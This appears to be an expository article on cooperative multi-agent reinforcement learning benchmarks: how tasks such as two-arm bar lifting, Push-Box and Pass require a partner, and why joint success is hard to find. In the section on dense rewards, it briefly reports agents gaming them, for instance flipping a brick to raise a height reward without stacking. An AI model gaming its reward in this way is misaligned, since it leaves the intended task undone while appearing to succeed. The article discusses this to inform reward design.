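# Benchmarks that require two agents to cooperate, and what they show about cooperative learning

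## Agents, joint actions and rewards paid only for success

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to reach a shared goal. An agent is anything that acts separately, such as a robot arm, a simulated ant or a player in a simulated football match. Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with fixed scoring, and some benchmarks include tasks that no agent can finish alone. Whether a high score on such a task proves that the agents have learned to cooperate depends on why the task needs a second agent, and on whether the agents work together or succeed without working together. Researchers who want to scale the result up also have to ask what changes when the task needs a third agent.

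*Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which two robot arms stand at opposite ends of a table and must lift a long bar 25 cm off it. The bar is too heavy for either arm to lift alone. The reward is 1 when the bar reaches that height and 0 at every other moment.

### Learning with one arm

Suppose first that the bar is light and one arm is enough. At each time step the world is in some state, here the arm's joint positions and the place and tilt of the bar. The arm takes an action, such as moving or closing its gripper. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and is now usually a neural network that gives a probability to each possible action. An episode is one attempt from the starting position to the end.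 In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), a simulated arm had 150 steps per episode, or 7.5 seconds, to stack one toy brick on another. A reinforcement learning algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. Only the algorithm uses the reward, so a finished policy can run without one.

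This set-up is formally a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward.

### Two arms and one reward

When two arms must lift the heavy bar, the outcome of each step depends on their joint action, the combination of what both arms do at that time step. The bar goes up if both arms raise their ends together, but at best tips if arm A raises its end while arm B waits. The two arms share one team reward, whatever each contributed.

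The usual formal model of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a list of nine items, $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$, though with a different letter for the observation sets. For the bar, the items are as follows.

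- $I$ is the set of agents: arm A and arm B.
- $S$ is the set of states of the whole scene, both arms and the bar included.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. A joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ takes one action from each agent.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the team reward.
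- $\Omega_i$ is the set of things agent $i$ can observe, for instance the images from a camera on its own wrist.
- $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the agents receive the observations $\mathbf{o}$ when joint action $\mathbf{a}$ has led to state $s'$.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most work uses either a horizon or a discount, seldom both.

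"Partially observable" means that an agent might not see the whole state. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its actions using only what it has seen itself. Agent $i$ therefore has its own policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the history of its own actions and observations. Because the policy uses this history, an arm whose wrist camera has lost sight of the bar can still act on where the bar was a moment ago. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, $\prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The aim of learning is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total of $\gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ over an episode.

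### One controller or two

A researcher can treat two arms as a single learner. Chitnis and colleagues model their bar task as an MDP with two agents, but a central policy reads the full state and chooses the actions for both arms. Amato points out that a team under central control is equivalent to a single-agent problem with joint actions, so any single-agent method applies. The drawback is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

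*Learning Diverse Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Human Demonstrations* (2024) instead models each two-handed task as a Dec-POMDP and gives each arm its own decentralised policy. Each policy takes its arm's observations as input and sets that arm's 22 joint angles.

A paper can call a result "multi-agent" whether the policy is central or decentralised, but the choice affects what a success shows. Under a central policy, one computation produces both A's and B's movements, so neither arm has to predict what the other will do. If the bar goes up, one learner has learned to control two bodies, much as a person carries a tray in both hands. Under decentralised policies, each arm acts on its own view and has to lift when its partner lifts, so success is some evidence of cooperation between separate actors.

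The number of agents also depends partly on how researchers choose to divide control. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) treats one ant-like robot as four agents, one for each leg. Amato notes that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, instead used one central agent to command a whole army.

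When every agent sees the full state, each can run a copy of a fixed central policy and carry out its own part. The policy of Chitnis and colleagues is close to this case, since for any given state it produces separate probability distributions for A and for B. Each arm could run its own copy, but the learning would stay central, with one network improving on the experience of both arms. When agents see different things, splitting the policy this way usually fails, because a central policy can make A's movement depend on something that only B has seen.

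The information available to agents can also differ between training and acting. In centralised training for decentralised execution, which Amato calls the most common arrangement, the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions while it learns, but each finished policy runs on its own agent's information. In fully decentralised learning, each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings, which keep changing because the others are learning too. *One Hand Watches The Other*, a 2026 paper on two-arm robots, deliberately takes this view, with each arm treating the other as one more moving object in the scene.

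Neither separate policies nor a single controller is better in every case. *MUSIC* (2026) compared the two on a pair of simulated hands that press keys. Separate policies learned faster and performed better by the end of training when the researchers had specified which hand should press which key. Without this assignment, a hand could raise its own reward by staying away from all the keys, and the single controller did better. Much of this failure comes from rewarding each hand separately instead of giving both a team reward. Separate policies may also help when a sensor fails on a real robot. *CoDDP* (Sun and Firoozi, 2026) notes that recent two-arm policies learned from demonstrations mostly use one network for both arms, so a faulty sensor on one arm can disrupt the movements of both. With one policy per arm, the fault need not directly affect the other arm, though that arm still has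 to cope with its partner's errors.

### Paying for success or for progress

A sparse binary reward, also called a 0-or-1 reward, is 1 in states that meet the goal and 0 in all others. A dense reward also gives credit for progress. In the bar-lifting task, it might reward each arm for moving its gripper closer to an end, then for gripping firmly, then for each centimetre the bar rises. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives a typical formula from a simulated kitchen. It adds the negative distance from gripper to handle to the negative distance from object to target, so the reward increases as both distances shrink.

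Nimonkar and colleagues stress that a sparse reward lets a user specify the goal with a single example of the desired outcome, whereas a dense reward takes work to design and can tie the agents to solutions the designer already knows. For a test of cooperation, the second drawback seems to me more important.

Rewarding each arm for gripping its own end would build in the division of labour that the experiment is meant to test.

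The sparse reward also matches what people want to know, which is whether the agents succeed. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) assumes that an episode gives a reward at most once, so the expected total reward equals the probability of success. If the task keeps giving rewards for as long as the bar stays up, the total measures time spent at the goal instead.

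Dense rewards are easier to exploit. For brick stacking, Popov and colleagues tried giving rewards of 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for finishing the stack. While they were designing such rewards, some agents learned a grip that made stacking impossible. Others held on to the brick because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. One flipped the brick over because its reward was based on the height of the brick's bottom face, which flipping raises without any stacking (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). Such extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that whatever an agent gains by moving towards a state it loses again by moving away.

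The bar task has the same weakness. One arm may be able to tip a bar that it cannot lift, so it would earn a reward based on the height of the higher end without any help. A sparse reward prevents most such exploits, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that a designer can misstate the final outcome too. For example, "raised by 25 cm" rules out tipping only if it refers to the whole bar.

The drawback is that the algorithm receives no signal before the first success. A near miss with the bar at 24 cm gets the same score as an arm waving in the air. Popov and colleagues saw this with a single arm. The sparse reward was enough for learning to grasp, and for learning to stack a brick already in the gripper, but on the full task learning never got started. Even after a success, the algorithm must work out which of many earlier actions mattered, a problem called credit assignment. With a team reward,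 it must also work out which agent's actions mattered.

Some remedies keep the sparse reward. Popov and colleagues started episodes at points along a successful run, and their arm learned the full task from the 0-or-1 reward alone. *RoboBallet* (2025), which trains teams of robots to reach a set of targets, uses hindsight experience replay. After a failed episode, the algorithm stores a copy with some targets moved to where the robots went, so the copy counts as a success. This worked about as well as a carefully tuned dense reward. It would probably help less with the bar at first, because until both arms lift together, the only goals they reach by accident have the bar on the table or tipped.

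### Exploration and intrinsic reward

Exploration means trying actions other than those that currently look best, to learn what they do. The simplest form is to act at random some of the time. With two agents, the random attempts also have to coincide, which makes success much rarer. Amato adds that a team must decide how much its members should coordinate their exploration, while each still acts on its own observations.

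One common aid is an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the learning algorithm computes for itself and adds to the task's own reward. The best-known version, curiosity, pays for outcomes that the algorithm's own model failed to predict. Chitnis and colleagues adapted the idea to pairs. They let each arm act alone and fitted a model, $f^A$ or $f^B$, of what that arm's actions do to the object. They then chained the two models to predict what would happen if the arms took turns, and paid the distance between that prediction and the real next state of the object, $\bar{s}$:

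$$r^{\text{intrinsic}} = \lVert \bar{s} - f^B(f^A(s)) \rVert$$

The models also take each arm's position and action as inputs. Neither model's training data includes a bar in the air, so when both arms lift at once, the prediction is wrong and the bonus is large. An intrinsic reward changes what the agents try, but researchers still judge them by the same goal.

### Success rate and sample efficiency

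The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agents reach the goal. Popov and colleagues' finished stacking policy succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. Sample efficiency measures how few steps of interaction a method needs to reach a given success rate. Their arm needed under 10 million steps, which would take 16 real robots less than ten hours. Papers usually show both measures in a learning curve, which plots success rate against steps.

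Such curves depend on which steps the researchers count. Chitnis and colleagues compare methods by the steps taken under the task's reward, which excludes the 100,000 steps of solo practice used to train each arm's model. This is defensible because the practice used no task reward, but on a real robot those steps would also take time.

A success rate also records only whether each episode succeeded. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, trained teams on several cooperative tasks and found policies with nearly identical total reward that coordinated quite differently. In one test, agents divided a set of jobs among themselves, and a penalty for choosing the same job changed how they coordinated but barely changed the total reward. Two bar-lifting policies could likewise both receive a reward of 1, even if one raised both ends together and the other tipped the bar back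 and forth until it happened to clear 25 cm.

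## How tasks are built so that one agent cannot succeed

When two arms lift a bar, that is evidence of teamwork only if one arm could not have lifted it alone. Researchers therefore build joint tasks, which no single agent can complete. Some papers call these tasks synergistic or tightly coupled. Designers can choose an object that one agent cannot handle, make a move work only when two agents make it at the same moment, add a door that closes unless an agent holds it open, or write a scoring rule that takes into account who took part.

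A task modeled as a Dec-POMDP can require a partner through $T$, the probabilities that determine what happens next, as with a heavy object or a closing door, or through $R$, the reward, as with a scoring rule. One arm cannot lift a heavy bar whatever the reward is, but one footballer can kick a ball into a goal even if the scoring rule requires a partner.

### Objects that one arm cannot handle

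Chitnis and colleagues simulate four tasks for a pair of arms at a table, all with a 0-or-1 reward.

- **Bar pickup.** The arms must lift the heavy bar by 25 cm. Its position and density change from episode to episode.
- **Ball pickup.** The arms must lift a slippery ball by 25 cm. It slips out when a single arm tries. Its position and friction vary.
- **Bottle opening.** The arms must turn a bottle's cap by 90° relative to its base. Position and size vary.
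- **Corkscrew rotating.** The arms must turn a corkscrew by 180° relative to its base. Position and size vary here too.

The bottle consists of two box-shaped blocks, one on top of the other, joined by a hinge. If one arm twists the cap and nothing holds the bottom block, both blocks turn together and the angle between them stays at zero. The corkscrew works the same way, so one arm has to hold the base while the other turns the top.

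How much this depends on small details is easy to work out. Let $\tau_h$ be the torque that turns the hinge and $\tau_t$ the largest torque that friction with the table can exert on the base before the base slips. A lone arm opens the bottle if $\tau_t > \tau_h$ and merely spins it if $\tau_t < \tau_h$. For a round base of radius $r$ that presses evenly on the table with force $N$, and a friction coefficient $\mu$,

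$$\tau_t = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mu N r.$$

If a half-kilogram bottle has a radius of 3.5 cm, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a cap hinge that resists with 1 newton-metre, friction with the table supplies only about 0.06 newton-metres, so one arm turning the cap spins the whole bottle. These numbers are illustrative, since the simulated bottle is made of boxes. With a base of about 9 kg, friction would supply the full 1 newton-metre and one arm could turn the cap alone. Bolting the base to the table would have the same effect. One arm could also succeed by spinning the whole bottle if the goal were to turn the cap 90° relative to the table. All these versions would still have two arms, one bottle and a shared reward, even though one arm would be enough.

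A lone arm might also press down on the cap while twisting, which would increase $N$ and therefore the friction. Chitnis and colleagues' arms cannot do this because they choose from a short list of hand-designed skills. In the bottle task, an arm can grasp from the top, grasp from the side, twist or do nothing. The twist skill has no adjustable settings, so the wrist turns wherever the gripper is. In the bar task, an arm can grasp from the top, lift by up to half a metre or do nothing. The claim that one arm cannot do these tasks therefore applies only to an arm with these skills. A researcher who gave the arms finer control would have to check it again.

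Each skill carries out a whole action, such as a grasp or a lift, in a single time step, so the arms have to choose matching skills but need not match each other's motor commands from moment to moment. If an arm cannot reach the position that a skill calls for, the simulator skips the skill but still uses up the step.

### Moves that work only at the same moment

In Push-Box, a task from *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), two agents must push a heavy box to the wall of a room of 15 by 15 cells. The box moves one cell when both agents push it in the same direction at the same time step. If one agent pushes alone, neither the box nor the agent moves. The team receives a reward of 1,000 if it gets the box to the wall within 300 steps.

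The two agents must push at the same time for every cell the box travels. In *Strangeness-driven Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Choi and Han (2022) keep this repeated coordination but remove the box. In their step game, two agents each pick one of two actions at the same moment. The game continues as long as the pair of choices pays 1, and ends at the first pair that pays 0 or at a set limit of 64, 128 or 256 steps.

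Other designs let the researcher set how many agents must push. *COOP²* (2026) tests teams of language models in a block-pushing world called CUBE. Moving a block of weight $w$ takes $w$ agents pushing from the same side at once. The block is also $w$ cells wide, so each side has just enough room for them. The agents must deliver every block to the rightmost column of a grid that is 8 by 8 by default. One agent can move a block of weight 1 alone, so the whole task requires cooperation only if every block weighs at least 2.

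A task needs simultaneous action if the agents could not complete it by taking turns. In Push-Box, for example, the box would never move with turn-taking. The intrinsic reward of Chitnis and colleagues is also based on comparing simultaneous action with turn-taking.

### Doors that someone must keep open

In Pass, also from Wang and colleagues, turn-taking is enough. Two agents start in the left room of a 30 by 30 grid. A door leads to the right room, each room has a switch, and the door is open only while somebody stands on at least one of the switches. The team receives 1,000 when both agents are in the right room. The solution has a fixed order:

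1. Agent A steps on the left switch and stays there.
2. Agent B walks through the open door.
3. B steps on the right switch and stays there.
4. A leaves the left switch and walks through.

A lone agent cannot get through, because the door shuts when the agent leaves the switch. If the door stayed open for a few seconds, or if the agent could leave a brick on the switch, one agent could cross without help. The team is rewarded only when both agents reach the right room, so B has to help A in return. If the team were rewarded as soon as either agent arrived, steps 3 and 4 would be unnecessary.

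Secret Room extends Pass to four rooms on a 25 by 25 grid, one large room on the left and three small ones on the right. The left switch opens all three doors, and the switch in each small room opens only that room's door. The agents receive the 1,000 reward when both are in the upper right room. The sequence of moves is the same as in Pass, but there are more false leads because two of the three small rooms give no reward.

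PressurePlate, a grid world that Kim and colleagues also use, requires more helpers. Each room has a closed doorway and a plate that works for only one assigned agent, so one helper cannot stand in for another. The assigned agent has to stay behind on its plate so that the others can move on, and it never catches up. The team finishes when the last remaining agent reaches the treasure chest in the final room.

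### Rules that count who took part

In the soccer task of Chitnis and colleagues, two simulated players receive a reward of 1 when the ball is kicked into a particular region, provided that each player has had possession at some point, for any length of time. The physics would let one player dribble the ball into the region alone, so only the reward rule makes the second player necessary.

Such a rule doesn't require the agents to learn much. A pass satisfies it, but so does a brief touch by one player before the other does the rest. The two touches can be far apart in time. Success on this task shows that both players had the ball, which is weaker evidence of teamwork than two arms holding a bar in the air.

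The multi-rover domain simulates exploration vehicles that must observe points of interest. Its coupling factor is the number of rovers that must observe a point together before it counts. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) uses a version in which the rovers must observe the point simultaneously and the team learns its reward only at the end of a 50-step episode. With one point on the map, that reward is either 0 or 1. If the coupling factor is 5 and four rovers arrive, the team gets 0, the same as if none had arrived.

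The difficulty of the task depends on the team size as well as the coupling factor, because a team can have more rovers than the factor requires. With a single point, Aydeniz and colleagues use teams of exactly the required size, from three rovers for a factor of 3 up to six for a factor of 6, so every rover has to go to the point. With two points, they use teams of six, eight and ten for factors of 3, 4 and 5. In the team of ten, any five rovers can observe a point, so there are 252 possible groups, compared with one in a team of five.

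Level-Based Foraging is a grid world in which agents gather food. Each agent and each food item has a level. An agent next to a food item can try to load it, and the attempt works if the levels of all agents loading at that moment add up to at least the level of the food. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives agent $i$ the reward

$$r^i = \frac{\text{FoodLevel} \times \text{AgentLevel}_i}{\sum \text{FoodLevels} \times \sum \text{LoadingAgentsLevel}},$$

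where the first sum runs over all food on the map and the second over the agents that loaded this item. Suppose the agents have levels 1 and 2 and the food items have levels 3 and 1. If both agents load the larger item together, the stronger one receives $\frac{3 \times 2}{4 \times 3} = 0.5$ and the weaker one 0.25. If the weaker agent then takes the small item alone, it receives another 0.25. The rewards add up to 1, and one quarter of that total needed no cooperation.

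*Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that in ordinary versions of the benchmark, the levels are random, and some food needs several agents while other food does not. In tasks whose names end in "-coop", every item is so large that all agents must load it together. In tasks whose names end in "-pen", an agent loses 0.1 reward for a failed attempt, such as when it starts loading before its partner arrives.

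The label "coop" does not always mean that. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the level of each food item to the sum of the three lowest agent levels, and concludes that no agent can collect food alone. This is true with two agents, since both levels enter the sum. With six agents, it depends on the range of levels. If every agent has level 1 or 2, the food has at least level 3 and no agent can take it alone, though an agent of level 2 and one of level 1 might take it together. If three agents had level 1 and another had level 3, the level 3 agent could take the food alone.

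### Strict and soft necessity

Cooperation is strictly necessary when no policy lets one agent reach the goal alone. If $V_i$ is the highest probability of success that agent $i$ can achieve on its own, this means $V_i = 0$ for every agent. Cooperation is softly necessary when one agent can sometimes reach the goal, or can earn some reward without reaching it, but a team does better.

Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, give a version of this for planning problems, where the effects of every action are known in advance. A problem is $k$-agent solvable if some $k$ of its agents can solve it. It has required cooperation if it is solvable but not 1-agent solvable, and it is minimally $k$-agent solvable if $k$ agents can solve it and $k-1$ cannot. Tasks in a benchmark for three agents ought to be minimally 3-agent solvable.

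Zhang and Kambhampati prove that deciding whether a problem requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it. Their proof takes any planning problem for one agent and adds a second agent, whose single action achieves the goal but works only after the first agent has taken one easy step. The two agents together can always solve the new problem. It requires cooperation exactly when the first agent could not have solved the original alone, so a fast test for required cooperation would also quickly determine whether any single-agent problem has a solution.

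On a small grid, it is easy to check that one agent cannot succeed. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count $L^{2(n+1)}$ states for Push-Box with $n$ agents on an $L$ by $L$ grid. With one agent on the 15 by 15 grid, there are 50,625 states, which a computer can search completely in moments. It is even quicker to read the rule, which shows that one agent never moves the box, so $V_i = 0$.

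Their analysis covers only actions taken one at a time, so it fits Pass but not Push-Box, which agents cannot solve by taking turns. They note that allowing simultaneous actions can only make required cooperation more common. Required cooperation, as they define it, also need not involve interaction. In one of their examples, two trucks stand at the same depot with two packages for two different towns, and both roads are one-way. A single truck cannot deliver both packages because it cannot come back. Two trucks can, and they never affect each other after dividing the packages. A benchmark can therefore require two agents and still test little more than the division of labour.

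Ant push is the clearest soft case among the six tasks of Chitnis and colleagues. Two simulated ants must move a large block into a particular region for a reward of 1. The stated reason for needing both is that ants "will often topple over" when they push the block by themselves, so one ant might sometimes stay upright and succeed. Positions and speeds in the simulator are continuous, so nobody can rule this out by checking every state. The direct check is a solo baseline, in which one agent attempts the whole task alone. A single success would show that the task does not strictly require two agents, but a failure would show only that one learning method did not find a way.

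The three-ant version has the same weakness. Chitnis and colleagues chose harder goal regions by hand so that all three ants would have to coordinate. In their three-player soccer task, by contrast, a goal counts only if all three players have had the ball, so two players cannot succeed.

Other tasks are soft because they also reward easier work. In Seuken and Zilberstein's Box Pushing task, which *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) includes, two agents share a 6 by 6 grid with one big box and two small ones. The agents earn a reward for pushing the small boxes and a larger one for pushing the big box together.

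In a similar task, Island, Wang and colleagues place two agents, nine treasures and a wandering beast on a 10 by 10 grid for 300 steps. Each treasure is worth 10 to the team, and killing the beast is worth 300. The beast starts with 8 units of energy and each agent with 5. In a straight fight, a lone agent and the beast each lose one unit per step, so the agent dies when the beast still has 3. By the rules in the paper's appendix, two agents attacking together do double damage and split the damage they take, so they win in four steps and lose 2 units each. The agents can therefore earn up to 90 without cooperating, and they have to leave the treasures and risk dying to discover the 300. A lone agent could still kill the beast if it can attack from outside the beast's range, because it would then take no damage.

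Large-island has four agents, sixteen treasures and a beast that has 16 units of energy and is worth 600. If the agents still have 5 units each and the same damage rule holds, two agents would win in eight steps and each lose 4 units, so two would be enough. A task can have more agents than it requires, and a result with four agents on such an island would not show four-way cooperation.

### What the tasks pay, and when

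The table sets out the rewards, along with what one agent could collect with no help.

| Task | Payment and timing | Available to one agent alone | Need for a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, ball, bottle, corkscrew | 1 when the object reaches its goal | 0 | Strict, from the physics and the available skills |
| Ant push | 1 when the block is in the region | 1, if the ant stays upright | Soft |
| Soccer | 1 when the ball is in the region and each player has had it | 0 | Strict, from the scoring rule |
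| Push-Box | 1,000 when the box is at the wall | 0 | Strict, from the movement rule |
| Pass and Secret Room | 1,000 when both agents are in the target room | 0 | Strict, from the door |
| Island | 10 per treasure, 300 for the beast, paid at once | Up to 90 | Soft |
| Rovers, in Aydeniz and colleagues | Team reward at the end of the episode; 0 or 1 with one point | 0 | Strict, from the coupling factor |
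| Level-Based Foraging, ordinary | Shares of a total of 1, paid as food is collected | Whatever food is small enough | Soft |
| Level-Based Foraging, "-coop" | The same | 0 | Strict, from the food levels |

If a task has only one reward, a reward of 1,000 carries the same information as a reward of 1, although the algorithm's settings have to suit the scale. On Island, agents can pursue either the reward of 300 or the treasures, so the ratio between those rewards matters.

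Timing and reward rules vary even between tasks with the same name. In the rover domain of *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020), the team receives a reward when enough rovers have gathered at a point, and a single rover inside the observation radius also receives a small reward of its own. In *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (2026), the team receives a reward at each time step, and a point becomes active only when enough rovers have stayed there for long enough. A rover that arrives alone therefore learns something useful in the 2020 version but nothing in the 2026 version. Results that two papers report for "coupling factor 3" may come from tasks of very different difficulty.

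A strict task can also reward work that needs no partner. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) uses a foraging task in which three agents must load the only food item at the same moment, within 20 steps. The team receives 0.33 the first time each agent reaches the food, and 1 for loading it. Agents that all reach the food but never load it still collect 0.99 of a possible 1.99. An average reward near 1 can therefore mean no cooperation at all, a problem the success rate does not have.

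Extra rewards do not always weaken a task in this way. Liu and colleagues made dense versions of Wang and colleagues' grid tasks by drawing rings around important places and giving a reward of 0.1 the first time the agents reach each ring. In dense Push-Box, the agents receive up to six of these rewards as the box approaches the wall. The box moves only when both push, so even the first 0.1 requires cooperation. Dense Island does not require cooperation for every reward, because it gives 1 each time the beast loses a unit of energy, and a lone agent can earn several of these rewards before dying.

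## Theory: why joint success is hard to find by trial and error

Suppose an untrained robot arm, choosing at random, makes the right move at the right moment once in a hundred tries. Two such arms choosing independently both get it right once in 10,000 tries, and three do so once in a million. If each of $n$ agents independently does its part with probability $p$, the chance of joint success is $p^n$ and the average wait for the first success is $1/p^n$ tries. If the reward is 1 for joint success and 0 otherwise, every reward the algorithm receives before that first success is 0.

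Multiplying the agents' chances of success is valid only if those chances are independent, and often they are not. For example, two arms may both be more likely to lift when their grippers are closed around the ends of the same bar and their policies can observe this. A central policy can directly give the joint action "both lift" a probability of 1%, but a policy with a separate probability distribution for each arm, like that of Chitnis and colleagues, cannot do this within a given state. Correlation can also make success less likely, for instance when two arms with the same tendencies keep reaching for the same end of the bar.

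Joint success is easier to find in tasks that let agents take turns. In Pass, agent A can stay on the switch while agent B explores. If A stays there for 20 steps and B has a 1% chance per step of walking through the open door, B gets through with probability $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Push-Box doesn't allow turn-taking, because both agents have to push at the same step each time they move the box one cell.

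Learning algorithms usually explore less than a random agent does. If each of $n$ agents acts at random with a small probability $\epsilon$, the chance that at least one is exploring is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, a formula that *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) takes from earlier work. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, adding a third agent raises this chance from 19% to 27%, so the team is disturbed more often. The chance that all the agents explore at once, and so try something new together, falls from 1% to 0.1%.

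*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent's exploration can undo coordination that a team already has. When the exploration lowers the team's reward, the partners learn from the drop as if it were a failure. They shift towards behaviour that is stable for each agent individually, and the joint behaviour collapses.

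### Counting states and joint actions

Liu and colleagues calculate the number of states in Push-Box as $L^{2(n+1)}$, where $L$ is the side length of the grid and $n$ is the number of agents. On a 15 by 15 grid, this gives 50,625 states with one agent, about 11.4 million with two, and about 2.56 billion with three. Each additional agent multiplies the count by 225.

The reward depends only on the position of the box, which has 225 possible values. A search that gives equal priority to every arrangement of the agents spends most of its effort on differences that cannot affect the reward. The exploration algorithm of Liu and colleagues therefore starts with small parts of the state, such as the box's position.

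This shortcut cannot help the agents find the first push. The box doesn't move until both agents push together, and only a few of the 50,625 combinations of cells they can stand in around it allow a joint push. If the box needed three agents, there would be 11.4 million combinations. After the first push, the shortcut helps a lot, because each new position of the box gives the agents a signal long before the box reaches the wall.

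To study the search over joint actions separately, Liu and colleagues analyse a matrix game, which has no states. Two agents simultaneously pick one of $l$ actions each, and a table they cannot see gives the payoff for each of the $m = l^2$ joint actions. Liu and colleagues compute how many steps the agents need to try every joint action at least once.

If the agents share a goal, they pick the least-tried joint action at each step and carry it out together. Every step covers a new joint action, so they need exactly $m$ steps. Without a shared goal, each agent picks at random, which amounts to drawing one of the $m$ joint actions at random each time. Once the agents have seen $i-1$ different joint actions, the chance that the next draw is new is $(m-i+1)/m$, so the average wait for a new one is $m/(m-i+1)$ steps. Adding up the waits gives

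$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{m}{m-i+1} = m\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}\right) = m H_m,$$

where $H_m$ is called the $m$-th harmonic number and grows roughly like the logarithm of $m$.

Two agents with ten actions each have 100 joint actions to try. Trying them all takes 100 steps with a shared goal and about 519 steps on average without one. More than half of the 519 steps are needed to find the last ten joint actions, because random choices keep repeating ones the agents have already tried.

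Liu and colleagues prove this only for two agents, but the derivation doesn't require $m$ to be a square, so it extends to three agents with $m = l^3$. If each has ten actions, the three agents need 1,000 steps with a shared goal and about 7,485 without one.

These figures overstate the benefit of coordinated exploration for a joint task with one solution, where the agents can stop searching once they have found it. If exactly one of the $m$ joint actions succeeds, random choice takes $m$ steps on average to find it, and a search without repeats takes $(m+1)/2$. For two agents, that is 100 steps compared with about 50, and for three agents, 1,000 compared with about 500. Sharing a goal therefore only halves the average search time, and adding a third agent still makes it ten times as long.

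Liu and colleagues' second claim is that testing each agent's actions separately can take fewer steps than searching over pairs of actions. Suppose each agent has $l$ actions and the payoff depends only on what agent 1 does. The agents can try each of agent 1's actions while agent 2 does anything, then do the same for agent 2. They will find the highest payoff within $2l$ steps. A search over pairs may need up to $l^2 - l + 1$ steps, since only $l$ of the $l^2$ pairs give the highest payoff and an unlucky search tries all the others first. With ten actions each, that is 20 steps against 91.

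Both are worst cases. On average, random search does well in this game, because one pair in ten gives the highest payoff and the agents find one after about ten steps. The assumption is also wrong for joint tasks, since agent 1 could collect a payoff that depends only on itself without any help. When the payoff depends on both agents, testing them separately can miss the best pair, so the team still has to search all $l^2$ pairs. The claim therefore supports the shortcut through the box's position only by analogy. The reward in Push-Box depends on a small part of the state, but changing that part takes both agents.

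### When a worse action looks safer

Agents can also come across the best joint action and learn to avoid it. Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with a matrix game they called the climbing game, in which both agents receive the number in the table.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
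| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play A. Early in training, though, each agent's partner plays roughly at random. Against a random partner, agent 1 averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, while agent 2 averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. So both agents settle on C, which earns the team 5.

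Agent 1 then discovers that B yields 6 against a partner who plays C, and switches to B. Agent 2 discovers that B yields 7 against B, and switches too. The pair stops there, because an agent that tries A while its partner stays with B gives the team a reward of −30. They have reached a Nash equilibrium, a joint action that no agent can improve by changing its own action alone. (A, A) is also an equilibrium, and a better one. But if the partner plays only A or B, A becomes the best choice for agent 1 only when the partner plays A more than 73% of the time, and for agent 2 only above about 77%. A partner that explores only occasionally plays A far less often than that.

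This effect is called relative overgeneralisation. The agents settle on a worse equilibrium because each agent's action in it does better on average across its partner's possible actions. Claus and Boutilier's simulated learners moved from (C, C) to (B, B) in this way. Claus and Boutilier also proved that learners of this kind almost surely reach an equilibrium if they explore less and less over time, but the proof does not guarantee that it is the best one.

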